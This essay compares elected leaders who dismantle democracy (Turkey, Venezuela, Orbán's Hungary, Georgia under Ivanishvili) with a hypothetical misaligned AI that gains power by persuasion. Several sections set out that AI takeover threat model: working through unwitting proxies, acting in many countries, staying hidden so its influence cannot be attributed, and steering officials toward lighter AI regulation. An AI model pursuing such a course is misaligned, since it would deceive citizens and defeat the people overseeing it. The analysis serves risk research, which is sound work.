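# How a Misaligned AI That Gains Power by Persuasion Differs from an Elected Leader Who Dismantles Democracy

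## How elected leaders dismantle democracy, and the comparison with AI

Democratic backsliding is the weakening of a democracy's institutions by the people who run the state. During the Cold War, the familiar threat to an elected government was a coup. Today the threat more often comes from a president or prime minister who wins office fairly and then removes the checks on that office, one law at a time. Such leaders tend to meet weaker resistance than soldiers who stage a coup. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect that a misaligned AI could gain power in a similar way, by persuading people. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. How far the comparison holds depends on the details of how elected leaders dismantle democracy.

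### Aggrandizement and coups

Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, gave the human case its usual name, executive aggrandizement. An elected aggrandizer is an elected executive who weakens the checks on their power one by one, through legal channels and without any change of ruler. The defining feature of executive aggrandizement is that each change is either put to some sort of vote or decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the result of a democratic mandate.

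A coup, by contrast, is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other state elites to oust a sitting executive. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a freely elected leader stays in office and suspends the constitution outright, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo counted five executive coups in the 1990s and, among democracies, only one between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. The share of successful coups whose makers claimed to be defending democratic legality and promised early elections rose from 35 percent before 1990 to 85 percent afterwards.

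The appearance of lawful procedure matters because it helps preserve legitimacy, the belief among citizens and officials that those in power hold it and use it rightfully. A seizure of power that appears to follow lawful procedure at every step is a legitimacy-mimicking power grab, and executive aggrandizement is the best-documented kind.

Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan is one of Bermeo's main examples. In 2010 voters approved some two dozen constitutional amendments, which the government had put to a referendum as a single package. Most strengthened civil liberties and social rights, but one let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014 the elected parliament passed a law that let the justice minister appoint members of the council overseeing judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts.

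Haggard and Kaufman, in *Backsliding* (2021), followed the process through sixteen countries, among them Venezuela, Poland and the United States, and proposed three mechanisms that drive it:

- **Polarization.** As a society divides into "us" and "them", centrist parties lose support, and voters become more willing to put up with abuses by their own side.
- **Control of the legislature.** An executive can do a good deal of damage alone, but needs a compliant legislature to change laws and institutions. In twelve of the sixteen countries the leader's side revised or amended the constitution, and in seven it removed limits on how many terms a leader may serve.
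- **Incrementalism.** Small steps have effects of their own. A weakened court makes the next attack, on the press or the electoral commission, easier. People also judge each step against the current state of affairs, so that every departure they accept shifts what looks normal.

Venezuela illustrates the pace. On a scale from 0 to 4, expert ratings of its high court's independence fell from 2.39 in 1997, the year before Hugo Chávez won the presidency, to 0.15 in 2011. Haggard and Kaufman acknowledge that they chose only countries where backsliding had occurred, so their cases can show how the mechanisms work but not how often a polarized country with a dominant ruling party avoids backsliding.

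### Why resistance is weak

Elected leaders who dismantle democracy are hard to oppose in large part because they use legal means. Changes to district boundaries or voter registration seem too technical to provoke mass protests, and healthy democracies make such changes routinely, so opponents struggle to prove a bad purpose. Judges and journalists who object are easy to dismiss as special interests defending a discredited order, a charge that Bermeo notes is sometimes partly true.

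Supporters often excuse undemocratic measures by their own party. *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy* (Bor and Mazepus, 2026) reports experiments with 5,008 people in the United States and Poland. The American participants read an invented news report about a state law that would let party politicians interfere with election results, and the Polish participants read about a plan to take control of the media. In both countries, people tolerated the measure more when their own party proposed it. Some participants also read a justification, either that the party had a majority mandate or that the other party threatened democracy, but this mattered less than which party proposed the measure. The justifications had little effect in the United States, where many participants could not recall them afterwards. In Poland, where the design pushed people to pay attention, they raised support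 slightly, and only among the party's own followers.

The leader's opponents often cannot agree on whether the leader has crossed a line. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, call this "regime uncertainty", meaning that people who all want to defend democracy disagree about whether it is under threat and, if so, how soon. In the Turkish referendum of 2010, many democrats judged each amendment by itself, found more good than bad, and voted for the package under the motto "Insufficient but Yes". Others read the same text, saw a plan to pack the courts, and talked of a boycott or a general strike.

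Such caution is reasonable. Cleary and Öztürk, in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?* (2020), consider an executive who issues a decree to get round a hostile legislature. If opponents treat the decree as a one-off but it is the start of a campaign, they miss their best chance to respond. If they treat it as an attack when it was a one-off, they waste resources and perhaps provoke what they feared. Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, model the same uncertainty formally. A government carries out a reform, and citizens must decide whether to replace the government before they know whether the reform opens the way to breaches of the rule of law.

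### The coordination problem in numbers

Disagreement is so damaging because people who resist alone seldom succeed. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated getting officials to respect rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Each person would resist only if enough others did, so everyone may stay passive even when most object.

The calculation for one person is short. In the general model that Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, use to compare formal theories, someone who opposes a measure pays a cost *c* and defeats the measure with probability *q*. If *B* is what defeating it is worth to that person, opposition pays when

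*q* × *B* > *c*, or equivalently *q* > *c* / *B*.

Suppose an official values successful resistance at 10 and loses 3 by joining, whether or not it succeeds, perhaps through a stalled career. The official joins only if the chance of success exceeds 3/10, or 0.3. When tanks surround the parliament, everyone knows that everyone else has seen them. The official may put the chance of success at 0.8, so the expected gain from joining is 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5. When an elected president issues an ambiguous decree, half the office may regard it as ordinary policy. If the official now puts the chance at 0.2, the expected gain is 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1, and the official does not join. The official has the same values and courage in both cases but makes a different guess about what other people will do, and that guess tends to be correct because colleagues are making the same one.

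The numbers are invented, and changing them can change the result. Stopping a single decree is probably worth less than stopping a coup. If it is worth 4, the threshold rises to 0.75 and resistance becomes even less likely. But if stopping the decree keeps its original value and the official loses only 1 by suing or voting against it, opposition is worth trying at any chance above 0.1, so the decree's 0.2 is enough. Grillo and colleagues treat *q* as the fixed strength of a single opponent, such as a court. In a coordination problem, *q* depends on how many others join, which is why the visibility of the offence matters so much.

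Coups are easy to recognize but not always easy to resist, because their visibility can also help the attacker. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how civilians could lose control of AI infrastructure, draws on a 2014 study by Singh that treats coups as contests over expectations inside armed forces, in which units are more likely to comply with whoever seems to be in control. A plotter who looks like the winner by morning may lower the official's estimate from 0.8 to below 0.3.

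### What slowness costs the leader

A leader who dismantles democracy gradually gives opponents time to organize. Bermeo is fairly hopeful about their chances, arguing that "power can be clawed back" as long as some electoral competition survives. Cleary and Öztürk compared Bolivia, Ecuador, Thailand, Turkey and Venezuela and found that opponents did better when they tried to limit particular measures and hold out for the next election. Opponents in Ecuador mostly did this, and Rafael Correa left office in 2017 with democratic institutions damaged but working. In Venezuela, a coalition of opposition leaders and military officers briefly arrested Chávez in 2002. Their attempt to remove him collapsed within days, and Chávez used it to purge the military and pose as the defender of democracy.

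Five countries are too few to settle the matter. Opponents may turn to desperate methods where the leader is already more dangerous, in which case their desperation is partly a result of that danger. Waiting is also risky, because each successful encroachment leaves the opposition weaker against the next one. Somer and McCoy count twenty-five countries that have had at least one episode of backsliding since 1990, of which only four had recovered their original quality of democracy. Their count predates the Hungarian election of April 2026.

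Researchers also disagree about the scale of the problem. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, agrees with Little and Meng that backsliding is much more limited than many people think, and that recent rulers have not entrenched themselves more effectively than their predecessors. If they are right, the slow method is less reliable than its reputation suggests, which should also temper expectations about an AI that copies it.

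### The comparison at its strongest

Here, a persuading AI means a misaligned AI that gets its way mainly by influencing people, not by hacking or force. The best argument for comparing it to an elected aggrandizer starts with the official at the desk. Aggrandizers succeed when no single step looks like the moment to resist, and a persuading AI could meet that condition more fully than any politician. Ministers, managers and voters would take every step themselves, with real authority and for reasons they believed. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes a situation in which officials go on signing the documents while machine-run infrastructure determines which options they have. Opponents would see a series of ordinary decisions by the people entitled to make them, so the official's estimate of 0.2 might well be too high.

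According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion would need to influence only the leaders of a hierarchical organization, because they influence everyone below them. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a forum post about a "soft" AI takeover, says that democratic societies protect new movements out of respect for self-determination, and that they would also protect a movement cultivated by an AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is mainly about small groups of people with exclusive access to advanced AI. It says such AI could help with political strategy, propaganda and finding weak points in constitutional safeguards. An AI acting for itself could presumably use the same skills.

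These arguments are about what could happen, and one piece of evidence from humans counts against them. In experiments by Bor and Mazepus, people forgave their own party, but the reasons it gave had little effect on them. An AI that relied on good reasons would therefore be using the weaker means of persuasion. To benefit from party loyalty, it would have to attach itself to a party or leader people already trusted. However, the experiments presented the reasons in a paragraph of a news report, which is a poor stand-in for weeks of conversation with a chatbot.

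### Four differences

A persuading AI differs from an elected aggrandizer in four ways that bear on resistance.

**A persuading AI holds no office.** An elected leader has formal authority, the legal right to give orders, make appointments or pass rules that comes with an office. Erdoğan could fill a court and Chávez could dismiss a workforce. A persuading AI can do neither and has to find someone who can. It also has no term of office that ends. Correa's opponents could wait because voters would sooner or later choose who held the presidency. Voters can remove an official who follows an AI's advice, but they can't vote out the AI itself. Viktor Orbán's rule in Hungary, from 2010 to 2026, is the fullest recent record of the powers an office gives a leader and the vulnerability that comes with it.

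**A misaligned AI works through many proxies**, people who act on its behalf, whether or not they know it. Aggrandizers also need helpers, but they recruit them largely in the open, by offering jobs and places on party lists. Coup-makers need secrecy, which is hard to keep because any conspirator can talk, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that traditional coups require numerous human conspirators. An AI could talk with many people at once and tell each of them very little. Unwitting proxies cannot reveal a plan they have never heard of, but the AI also cannot count on them to do anything they would find strange.

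**A misaligned AI can act in several countries at once.** Erdoğan's power to appoint judges ended at the Turkish border. A widely used AI system has users in many countries, and could encourage a lenient law in one while building influence in a ministry in another. No national court or parliament would see the whole pattern. But acting in more countries also gives the AI's plan more places to fail, and discovery in one country would alert the others.

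**It need not want formal authority.** Even an AI that holds no office may need decisions that only officials can make. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that a power-seeking AI might steer politics towards more data centres, lighter regulation of AI, greater concentration of power and progress in robotics. Legislators or regulators would have to approve lighter regulation, and data centres usually need permits. An AI with those aims would therefore depend on officials much as a lobbyist does, and opponents could challenge the officials' public acts. An AI that wanted only to keep running on rented servers and to collect money might need no official act. Opponents would then have no decree to challenge, although the AI would also be a long way from governing anyone.

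The distinction affects how much of the research on backsliding applies to AI. Bermeo defines backsliding as "state-led", Haggard and Kaufman restrict it to the actions of duly elected governments, and Grillo and colleagues restrict it to the removal of constraints on democratically elected executives. An AI outside the state fits these definitions only through officials who act for it, knowingly or not. Research on aggrandizers therefore applies once an official starts acting for the AI. The earlier stage, in which the AI wins that official over, is better compared to the work of financiers, spymasters and foreign influence campaigns.

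### When the actor is hidden

Opponents of Chávez and Erdoğan argued for years over what each man intended, but they knew who they were opposing. If a persuading AI stays hidden, its opponents must agree that an actor exists before they can discuss its aims. They need attribution, which means showing who is behind an act to a standard that officials, courts or voters accept.

The official's calculation shows how this extra step can prevent resistance. Suppose the official sees a 0.3 chance that colleagues will accept that an AI is behind a run of odd decisions. If they accept it, resistance would succeed with probability 0.8; otherwise it would fail. The chance of success is then 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is below the threshold of 0.3. The official would therefore stay passive, as with the ambiguous decree, even though the threat is as grave as a coup. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway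 Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover with the Chilean coup of 1973 and makes the same point, that such an event is harder to prevent when people can detect fewer signs of it beforehand.

People can often resist without knowing who is responsible, contrary to what the calculation assumes. A court can strike down an unlawful decree without knowing who devised it, and voters can reject a bad policy on its merits. Hiding protects an AI best when the individual measures look harmless and only their common source would alarm anyone. But a hidden AI has no followers of its own to mobilize, whereas Chávez survived the 2002 coup attempt partly because his supporters knew whom they were backing. A hidden AI also cannot claim that the voters chose it.

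### Questions for the cases

Real cases, human and AI, can test these differences if the same four questions go to each of them:

1. Who held the legal authority for the steps that mattered?
2. What could opponents point to, and would officials, courts or voters have accepted it as proof?
3. How did the person or system behind the attempt control its helpers?
4. What stopped the attempt, or could have stopped it?

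For Venezuela under Chávez, the answers are mostly on the public record. Authority lay with an elected president, an elected constituent assembly and, later, a friendly majority in congress. Opponents could point early on to the assembly's takeover of legislative powers, and the president of the Supreme Court resigned over it. But the rest of the court had reluctantly approved the takeover, and voters endorsed the new constitution. Chávez controlled the people whose help he needed by appointing and dismissing them. His majority enlarged the Supreme Court from twenty to thirty-two members and filled the vacancies with loyalists, and he dismissed 19,000 striking oil workers. Neither the coup of 2002 nor the recall referendum of 2004 ended his presidency. The opposition parties might have kept some seats in the legislature in the 2005 election, but they boycotted it and Chávez took complete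 control. In 2015, two years after his death, the opposition ran joint candidates and won a supermajority in the legislature.

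## Hungary, 2010 to 2026: what holding office gives and what it exposes

Viktor Orbán governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026 and then lost an election under rules that his own party, the nationalist Fidesz, had written. He had also been prime minister from 1998 to 2002. During his sixteen years in power, he weakened the checks on his government by using the powers of office to pass laws, appoint people, spend public money and command officials, but holding office also made him answerable for the results.

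### Five steps and the powers behind them

In 2010 Fidesz won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats. Hungary's election law, negotiated in 1989, gave a large bonus to whichever party came first, and earlier winners had profited from it too. Two-thirds of the single-chamber parliament is also enough to amend the constitution. *How Viktor Orbán Wins* (Scheppele, 2022) explains that a coalition of Socialists and liberals had passed that threshold in 1994 and, to calm fears, had added a clause requiring four-fifths of parliament to approve an entirely new constitution. The clause itself was not protected by the four-fifths rule, so Orbán's majority removed it, and amended the constitution twelve times within a year. Opponents could hardly object to the majority itself, because Fidesz had won it fairly. The Socialists had lost their credibility after a leaked recording showed that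 their leader had lied about the economy, and a new far-right party, Jobbik, looked more alarming than Fidesz.

The government drafted the new constitution of 2011 behind closed doors, and parliament debated it for nine days before passing it on a party-line vote. Many of the accompanying statutes were "cardinal laws", which only another two-thirds vote can change, so a later government with an ordinary majority would be bound by them. Fidesz passed hundreds of laws in 2010 and 2011, which does not fit the usual picture of democracy being dismantled in small, slow steps. Opponents had little time to organize against any one measure, and each measure had the votes that the rules required.

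Judges could still have blocked some of this. The constitution lowered their compulsory retirement age from 70 to 62, which forced 274 of them out in early 2012, and the Constitutional Court grew from eleven members to fifteen. Williamson, Akor and Edgell's *Democracy in Trouble* (2024), which compares nine episodes of aggrandizement, describes how Fidesz filled the vacancies with people close to the party. Fidesz used legislation to create the openings and its power of appointment to fill them. A retirement age is hard to protest against because it applies to good and bad judges alike and singles out nobody by name. The European Court of Justice eventually ruled against the lower retirement age, but the replacements were already at work, and the government paid the older judges compensation and gave them different positions.

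Fidesz also changed the election rules through legislation. The constitution had cut parliament roughly in half, to 199 seats, which most people welcomed because the old parliament was large and expensive. Every constituency then had to be redrawn. Fidesz did this in private and wrote the boundaries into a cardinal law. Constituencies ranged from about 60,000 voters to about 90,000, and the large ones were in areas where the left was strong. The election law also abolished runoffs, so a candidate facing a divided opposition could win with far less than half the vote.

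Fidesz also made a less visible change to how surplus votes are counted. Voters fill 106 seats by constituency and 93 from party lists. Under the old law, votes for a losing constituency candidate went to that candidate's party list. The new law also gave the winner's list any votes beyond those needed to win. If a Fidesz candidate beat a rival by 30,000 votes to 20,000, the rival's list gained 20,000 votes and the Fidesz list gained 9,999, because 20,001 would have been enough to win the seat. By the count in *How Viktor Orbán Wins*, this rule brought Fidesz six extra seats in 2014, five in 2018 and six in 2022, and without them it would have missed a two-thirds majority each time. Few people are likely to protest against such a technical rule. Fidesz kept adjusting the rules as its opponents learned to cooperate. In 2020 it required every party with a national list to run candidates in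 at least 71 constituencies, up from 27, which made joint candidates harder to arrange.

The government gained control of the media mostly through its budget. In 2010 it stopped advertising in critical outlets and threatened to end its contracts with private companies that kept advertising in them. From 2011 a media council controlled by Fidesz could impose ruinous fines. Friends of Orbán bought the weakened outlets cheaply, state advertising resumed, and after the 2018 election loyal owners donated more than 500 outlets to a single foundation. Newspapers were struggling everywhere in those years, so the failures in Hungary did not stand out to observers abroad, and opponents could not point to a jailed editor or a censor's order.

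Public money also reached voters directly. By 2016 a public works programme employed about 223,000 people in jobs that local mayors, mostly loyal to Fidesz, could grant or withdraw.

The power to command is most visible at the end of Orbán's rule. From 2022, a "state of danger" that the government repeatedly extended let it issue decrees restricting basic rights. Shortly before the 2026 election, a former police captain, Bence Szabó, described in an interview how the domestic intelligence service had tried to recruit moles inside the main opposition party and had used a police unit for child pornography cases to investigate two of the party's IT specialists (Ésik 2026, *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán*).

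### What office exposed Orbán to

In 2022 Scheppele concluded that Orbán could "remain in power indefinitely" as long as he controlled the election rules, and he still controlled them in 2026.

After sixteen years of Orbán's government, voters knew whom to blame for the state of the country. Growth had stalled, and inflation had been among the highest in the European Union. Kelemen's *How Hungary Escaped Electoral Autocracy* (2026) argues that many voters had known about the government's corruption but tolerated it while their living standards rose. PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026), a note from a Polish foreign policy institute, observes that Orbán could not credibly campaign on his economic and social achievements and instead presented himself as a protector against war. A 2024 scandal over a presidential pardon in a child sexual abuse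 case had already damaged his party's claim to defend families.

The European Union had procedures for acting against a government it could hold responsible, though for a decade its money had mainly helped Orbán. Hungary received more EU funding per head than any other member state, and by Kelemen's account Orbán used it to maintain a patronage network while partners in Europe's main centre-right alliance shielded him. At the end of 2022 the member states suspended part of the funding under a regulation that ties payments to the rule of law. In 2023 the European Commission released about €10.2 billion of other funds after deciding that Hungary had met the conditions on judicial independence. The European Parliament challenged that decision in court. Up to €10 billion was still frozen when Hungarians voted in 2026.

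Kelemen considers this pressure crucial because it slowed the economy and began to break up the patronage network. The Centre for European Reform's *After the election* (2026) attributes the defeat "first and foremost" to domestic causes. The two views are compatible, since freezing funds hurts a government through its domestic economy, but neither separates the effect of the freeze from that of inflation or bad public services.

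Orbán also had to face voters every four years. His emergency decrees did not directly amend the election legislation, according to the Council of Europe observers' report, *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026). He based his claim to govern on winning elections, and cancelling one would have been an unmistakable offence that his opponents could point to, unlike his lawful methods. Laczó (2026), in *Why Viktor Orbán Is in Trouble*, adds that EU membership gave him a reason to keep up democratic appearances.

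Insiders were also a danger, because a patronage system depends on many people who know how it works. Lajos Simicska, a businessman who owned pro-government media, was an early defector. He turned his outlets against Orbán before the 2018 election but failed, then surrendered his companies to loyalists and fled the country after what *How Viktor Orbán Wins* describes as an assassination threat.

Péter Magyar had less for the state to confiscate. He was a lawyer who had belonged to Fidesz for twenty years, and in 2024 he took over Tisza, a dormant party. He knew how Fidesz ran its elections, and as a conservative he could appeal to people who would never vote for the left. *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (Scheppele, 2026) reports that the security services infiltrated his campaign and that a prosecutor loyal to Orbán pursued him for a minor offence. But Magyar had won a seat in the European Parliament,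 which refused to lift his immunity.

### The election of 12 April 2026

Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats, eight more than it needed to amend the constitution. Early reports gave it 138. The total rose after officials had processed postal votes, votes from embassies and consulates, and votes that people had cast away from home, as Reuters' *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026) explained. The official results in Hispán's report are these:

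| Party | List vote | Constituency seats | List seats | Total seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 53.2% | 96 | 45 | 141 |
| Fidesz and its Christian Democratic ally | 38.6% | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| Mi Hazánk (far right) | 5.6% | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Turnout was 79.56 percent, a record. Orbán conceded the same night.

The seat bonus for the largest party now went to Tisza. Fidesz had turned 53 percent of the vote into 68 percent of the seats in 2010, and Tisza turned almost the same share into 71 percent. Kelemen points out that Orbán had designed the rules assuming his opponents would stay divided. This time several smaller parties withdrew their national lists to help Tisza.

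The 2026 election was unfair. The *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) by ODIHR, the election observation body of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, found that voters had a genuine choice but that the ruling party benefited from biased media and the misuse of public office and state resources. In 2024, parliament redrew more than a third of the constituencies without involving an independent body. On the main public television channel, the government and Fidesz together received about 65 percent of news airtime, mostly neutral or positive, while Tisza received 29 percent, mostly negative.

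Magyar bypassed the broadcasters by touring the countryside, sometimes holding six or eight rallies a day in villages where supporting the opposition could cost people their jobs. Ésik describes rural voters who kept "carefully blank faces" when politics came up, until they realized that their neighbours felt as they did. Scheppele writes that the growing rallies showed people how many others wanted change. The rallies thus raised each person's estimate of the chance that resistance would succeed, a factor in the official's calculation in the previous section. Both writers were explaining, within weeks of the vote, a result they welcomed, and neither measured what rural voters had believed beforehand. Public polls had also shown Tisza ahead for more than a year, so people could have learned of its support without the rallies.

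Orbán's supporters mostly stayed with him. Fidesz's vote fell from about 2.8 million in 2022 to 2.46 million. According to Ésik, a wave of people who had seemed permanently passive outnumbered his supporters.

### Did Orbán defeat himself?

Williamson and colleagues matched five democracies that survived an elected leader's attempt to concentrate power with similar democracies that broke down. The survivors were India under Indira Gandhi in the 1970s, Bulgaria, Ecuador, South Korea and Slovenia. In all five, leaders mismanaged the economy or became caught up in corruption, and protests followed. The leaders then overestimated their own popularity and underestimated the institutions that could still check them. Williamson and colleagues suggest that democracies often survive "by mistake".

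South Korea is the clearest example of an institutional check. President Park Geun-hye's adviser extorted $65 million from more than fifty companies, the legislature impeached Park in December 2016, and the Constitutional Court removed her three months later. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa gave in to protesters and agreed not to run again, probably expecting his ally Lenín Moreno to hold the presidency until he could return. Moreno won, reversed many of Correa's policies and sought corruption charges against him.

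Hungary is on the other side of the paper's comparison, which counts its democracy as having broken down in 2018. The paper was written while Orbán was still in power, and it attributes his success partly to largely avoiding major scandals and using nationalist appeals to direct blame elsewhere. The pardon scandal and the stagnant economy therefore fit the paper's pattern, though they came later. So does the confidence of the ruling camp, which ridiculed pollsters who forecast its defeat. Laczó was writing about Orbán's "unforced errors" before the vote, so that diagnosis at least does not depend on hindsight.

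Elsewhere, hindsight is a problem, since Correa's bargain would look shrewd if Moreno had stayed loyal. Nine cases is also a small sample, as Williamson and colleagues acknowledge, and errors alone did not remove anyone from office. Journalists exposed the corruption in all five surviving democracies. Park faced an independent court, and the party of Slovenia's prime minister, Janez Janša, never had a parliamentary majority on its own. Orbán's government had been corrupt for years without losing, and in 2022 it beat the best organized opposition it had faced until then. His errors gave Magyar an opportunity that a weaker challenger might well have wasted.

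For the comparison with AI, the kind of error matters more than the number. Most of these leaders failed at the work of governing, such as managing an economy or awarding contracts honestly. A persuading AI would not have that work, so it would not lose support by, for example, running hospitals badly. It could still ruin its plan by approaching the wrong person.

### What office supplied and what it cost

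The powers of an office pass to whoever holds it next, but an aggrandizer who loses office can keep some influence through the people he appointed. Magyar's government ended the state of danger on 14 May 2026, and a month later parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office. Orbán's appointments were harder to undo. Fidesz's majority had chosen election commissioners with mandates until September 2031, and President Tamás Sulyok's term was to run until 2029. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026) warns that such "entrenched veto players" remain and that the new government has inherited an empty treasury.

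A persuading AI would itself have none of the advantages listed below, but it would also avoid most of the disadvantages of holding office, at least while it stayed hidden. A person can avoid some of them too by ruling without a state office, as in Georgia since 2013.

| | Orbán's Hungary | A persuading AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Office supplied** | | |
| Legislation | A new constitution and election law | Lacks it. It could draft a bill, but legislators would have to pass it. |
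| Appointment | Judges, election commissioners, media regulators | Lacks it. It could recommend people to those who appoint. |
| Public money | State advertising, public works jobs | Lacks it. It might control private money. |
| Command | Police, intelligence officers, rule by decree | Lacks it. Nobody has a duty to obey it. |
| An electoral mandate | Four election victories in a row | Lacks it. It could only shelter behind an elected official's mandate. |
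| **Office cost** | | |
| A name to blame | Anger over prices and corruption fell on Orbán | Avoids this while hidden. Once people know of it, they can also blame its developer. |
| A record in government | Stagnation and poor public services | Avoids this. The officials it advised would own the results. |
| A fixed election date | 12 April 2026 | Avoids this, but could lose its officials at an election. |
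| Procedures against a responsible government | Suspended EU funds | Avoids these. Regulators could act against the company that runs it. |
| Insiders who can defect | Simicska, Magyar, Szabó | Avoids part of this. Unwitting helpers know little, but the developer's staff might find evidence in its records. |
| Powers that pass to a successor | Tisza's two-thirds majority | Avoids this. Its influence over people does not come with a post that a rival can win. |

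## Georgia since 2013: ruling without a state office

Bidzina Ivanishvili was prime minister of Georgia from 2012 to 2013 and has held no state office since. He made billions in metals and telecoms in Russia in the 1990s, founded the Georgian Dream party in 2012 and won that year's parliamentary election with it. The party has governed since. Reuters' *US imposes sanctions on Georgian ex-prime minister, billionaire Ivanishvili* (2024) describes him as "widely seen as the country's de facto leader". If that is right, he has kept many of the powers that Orbán drew from office without some of its burdens.

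### The case for calling him the ruler

*Is Georgia a Captured State?* (Transparency International Georgia, 2020) gives the most detailed case. It lists former employees of Ivanishvili in the highest executive posts, including ministers, prosecutors and security chiefs. Their careers alone prove little, because a businessman who starts a party will recruit people he trusts, and party founders in many democracies influence governments they do not sit in.

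Statements by insiders are better evidence. Irakli Garibashvili, who served twice as prime minister, said of the leadership changes that "the mandate belonged, belongs to Mr. Bidzina". He was a loyal party member at the time and had no obvious reason to belittle an office he had held. Davit Usupashvili, speaker of parliament from 2012 to 2015, said that prime ministers were not entirely free to choose their own ministers, and that Ivanishvili sometimes attended meetings about cabinet changes without official status. According to Usupashvili, Ivanishvili took a particular interest in the prosecutor's office and the security service.

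Ivanishvili describes a smaller role for himself. In remarks quoted in JAMnews' *How does oligarch Bidzina Ivanishvili de facto rule Georgia?*, he said that officials sometimes consulted him, that they might have ignored his advice, and that he had told his team it would be "absolutely free". The government denied that he ruled informally but acknowledged that it often asked his opinion, including on important appointments. According to Geotimes' *ირაკლი კობახიძე* (2026), Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze said in Dublin in November 2026 that Ivanishvili of course played a very important role, and that he also had an official status as the party's founder and honorary chairman. Kobakhidze added that the people were the best judges, and that 54 percent of voters had backed Georgian Dream at the last parliamentary election.

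That election, in October 2024, is disputed. The European Parliament's resolution *2025 Commission report on Georgia* (2026) calls it "rigged". In InterPressNews' *Irakli Kobakhidze*, Kobakhidze replies that ODIHR's observers described it as competitive despite certain shortcomings.

Both sides therefore agree that Ivanishvili is influential and that officials consult him about appointments, but they disagree about whether officials can refuse him. At least one official, Giorgi Margvelashvili, did. He became president as the party's candidate, then fell out with Ivanishvili and vetoed eleven bills in four years. Ivanishvili said he regretted that Margvelashvili was "showing character", but the president had a fixed term and served it out. Prime ministers had no such protection because they depended on the party's majority in parliament.

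### Money, former employees and the party

In 2020 Transparency International Georgia put Ivanishvili's wealth at $5.5 billion, or about 30 percent of the country's annual output. Between the two rounds of the 2018 presidential election, his Cartu Foundation promised to write off the debts of 600,000 people, in a country of fewer than four million. The candidate Georgian Dream supported won the second round. Most of the evidence about his hold on officials, however, concerns jobs and careers rather than the direct bribes that Peru's government relied on in the 1990s.

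Former employees of Ivanishvili filled the posts that could have been most dangerous to him. The interior minister and the head of the state protection service had each run his bodyguards. One prosecutor general had been his personal lawyer, and the head of the State Security Service had held leading positions in several of his companies. The law requires the prosecutor general and the security chief to be impartial. During a dispute with a Swiss bank in a Bermuda court, Ivanishvili described Garibashvili as his personal secretary, who had sent his letters and made money transfers.

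From 2016 to 2019, Georgian Dream had enough seats in parliament to amend the constitution. Transparency International Georgia describes several meetings in 2015 and 2016 between senior officials, a group of influential judges and Ivanishvili, who was then a private citizen. It says they reached an understanding to support each other. The judges' group later gained a majority on both the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court, with help from Georgian Dream's majority in parliament.

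Informal control leaves few documents, so responsibility is hard to prove. After mass protests in 2019, Ivanishvili promised that the next parliamentary election would be fully proportional, but several of his party's deputies voted the change down. Guro Imnadze, a lawyer at Georgia's Center for Social Justice, told JAMnews that the deputies were carrying out an informal order. They may also have been protecting their own seats. The public record does not show whether they disobeyed Ivanishvili or he let them break his promise.

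Five people have served as prime minister since he left the post:

| Prime minister | In office | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| Irakli Garibashvili | 2013–2015 | Resigned abruptly. Ivanishvili confirmed that Garibashvili had consulted him first. |
| Giorgi Kvirikashvili | 2015–2018 | Resigned, citing fundamental disagreements with Ivanishvili. |
| Mamuka Bakhtadze | 2018–2019 | Resigned in a Facebook post. Ivanishvili thanked him for his "civilised departure". |
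| Giorgi Gakharia | 2019–2021 | Resigned in protest after trying in vain to reach Ivanishvili. |
| Irakli Garibashvili | 2021–2024 | Made way for Kobakhidze and left politics in April 2025. |
| Irakli Kobakhidze | Since 2024 | Still in office. |

Parliament played little part in Georgia's frequent changes of prime minister, although the constitution makes the government accountable to it. According to Transparency International Georgia, nobody consulted the parliamentary majority about Garibashvili's first resignation. Parliament's small role is stronger evidence of a hidden ruler than the frequency of the changes, since Italy changed prime ministers often for decades without a hidden ruler.

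### Helpers who fell from favour

Garibashvili is now in prison. In October 2025 the security services said they had seized more than $7 million in cash from his home and other properties. On 12 January 2026 he pleaded guilty to money laundering and received a five-year sentence and a fine of one million lari, about $370,000, according to OC Media's *Former Georgian Prime Minister Irakli Gharibashvili sentenced to 5 years in prison*. By then Grigol Liluashvili, the security chief who had once managed Ivanishvili's companies, was under arrest on bribery charges. The news site Caucasian Knot later reported that Garibashvili's defence minister, Juansher Burchuladze, had been convicted and that a former economy minister whom investigators had questioned had left Georgia.

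The party presents the arrests as a fight against corruption that does not spare its own members. Transparency International Georgia, quoted in *Billionaire Ivanishvili turns against former proteges in Georgia* (2026), considers them selective justice. It says that most of those under investigation belong to networks around Garibashvili or Liluashvili that have lost a factional struggle, and that Ivanishvili's reasons for turning on them remain unclear. Both explanations can be true. The European Parliament accepts that there was credible evidence against Garibashvili but doubts that he received a fair trial.

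The case against Gakharia looks more political. After resigning, he founded an opposition party. He was living abroad when prosecutors charged him in November 2025 over two episodes, according to JAMnews' *Georgian court upholds in absentia detention of opposition figure Giorgi Gakharia*. One is the violent dispersal of a protest six years earlier, in June 2019, when he was interior minister. Georgian Dream made him prime minister less than three months after it.

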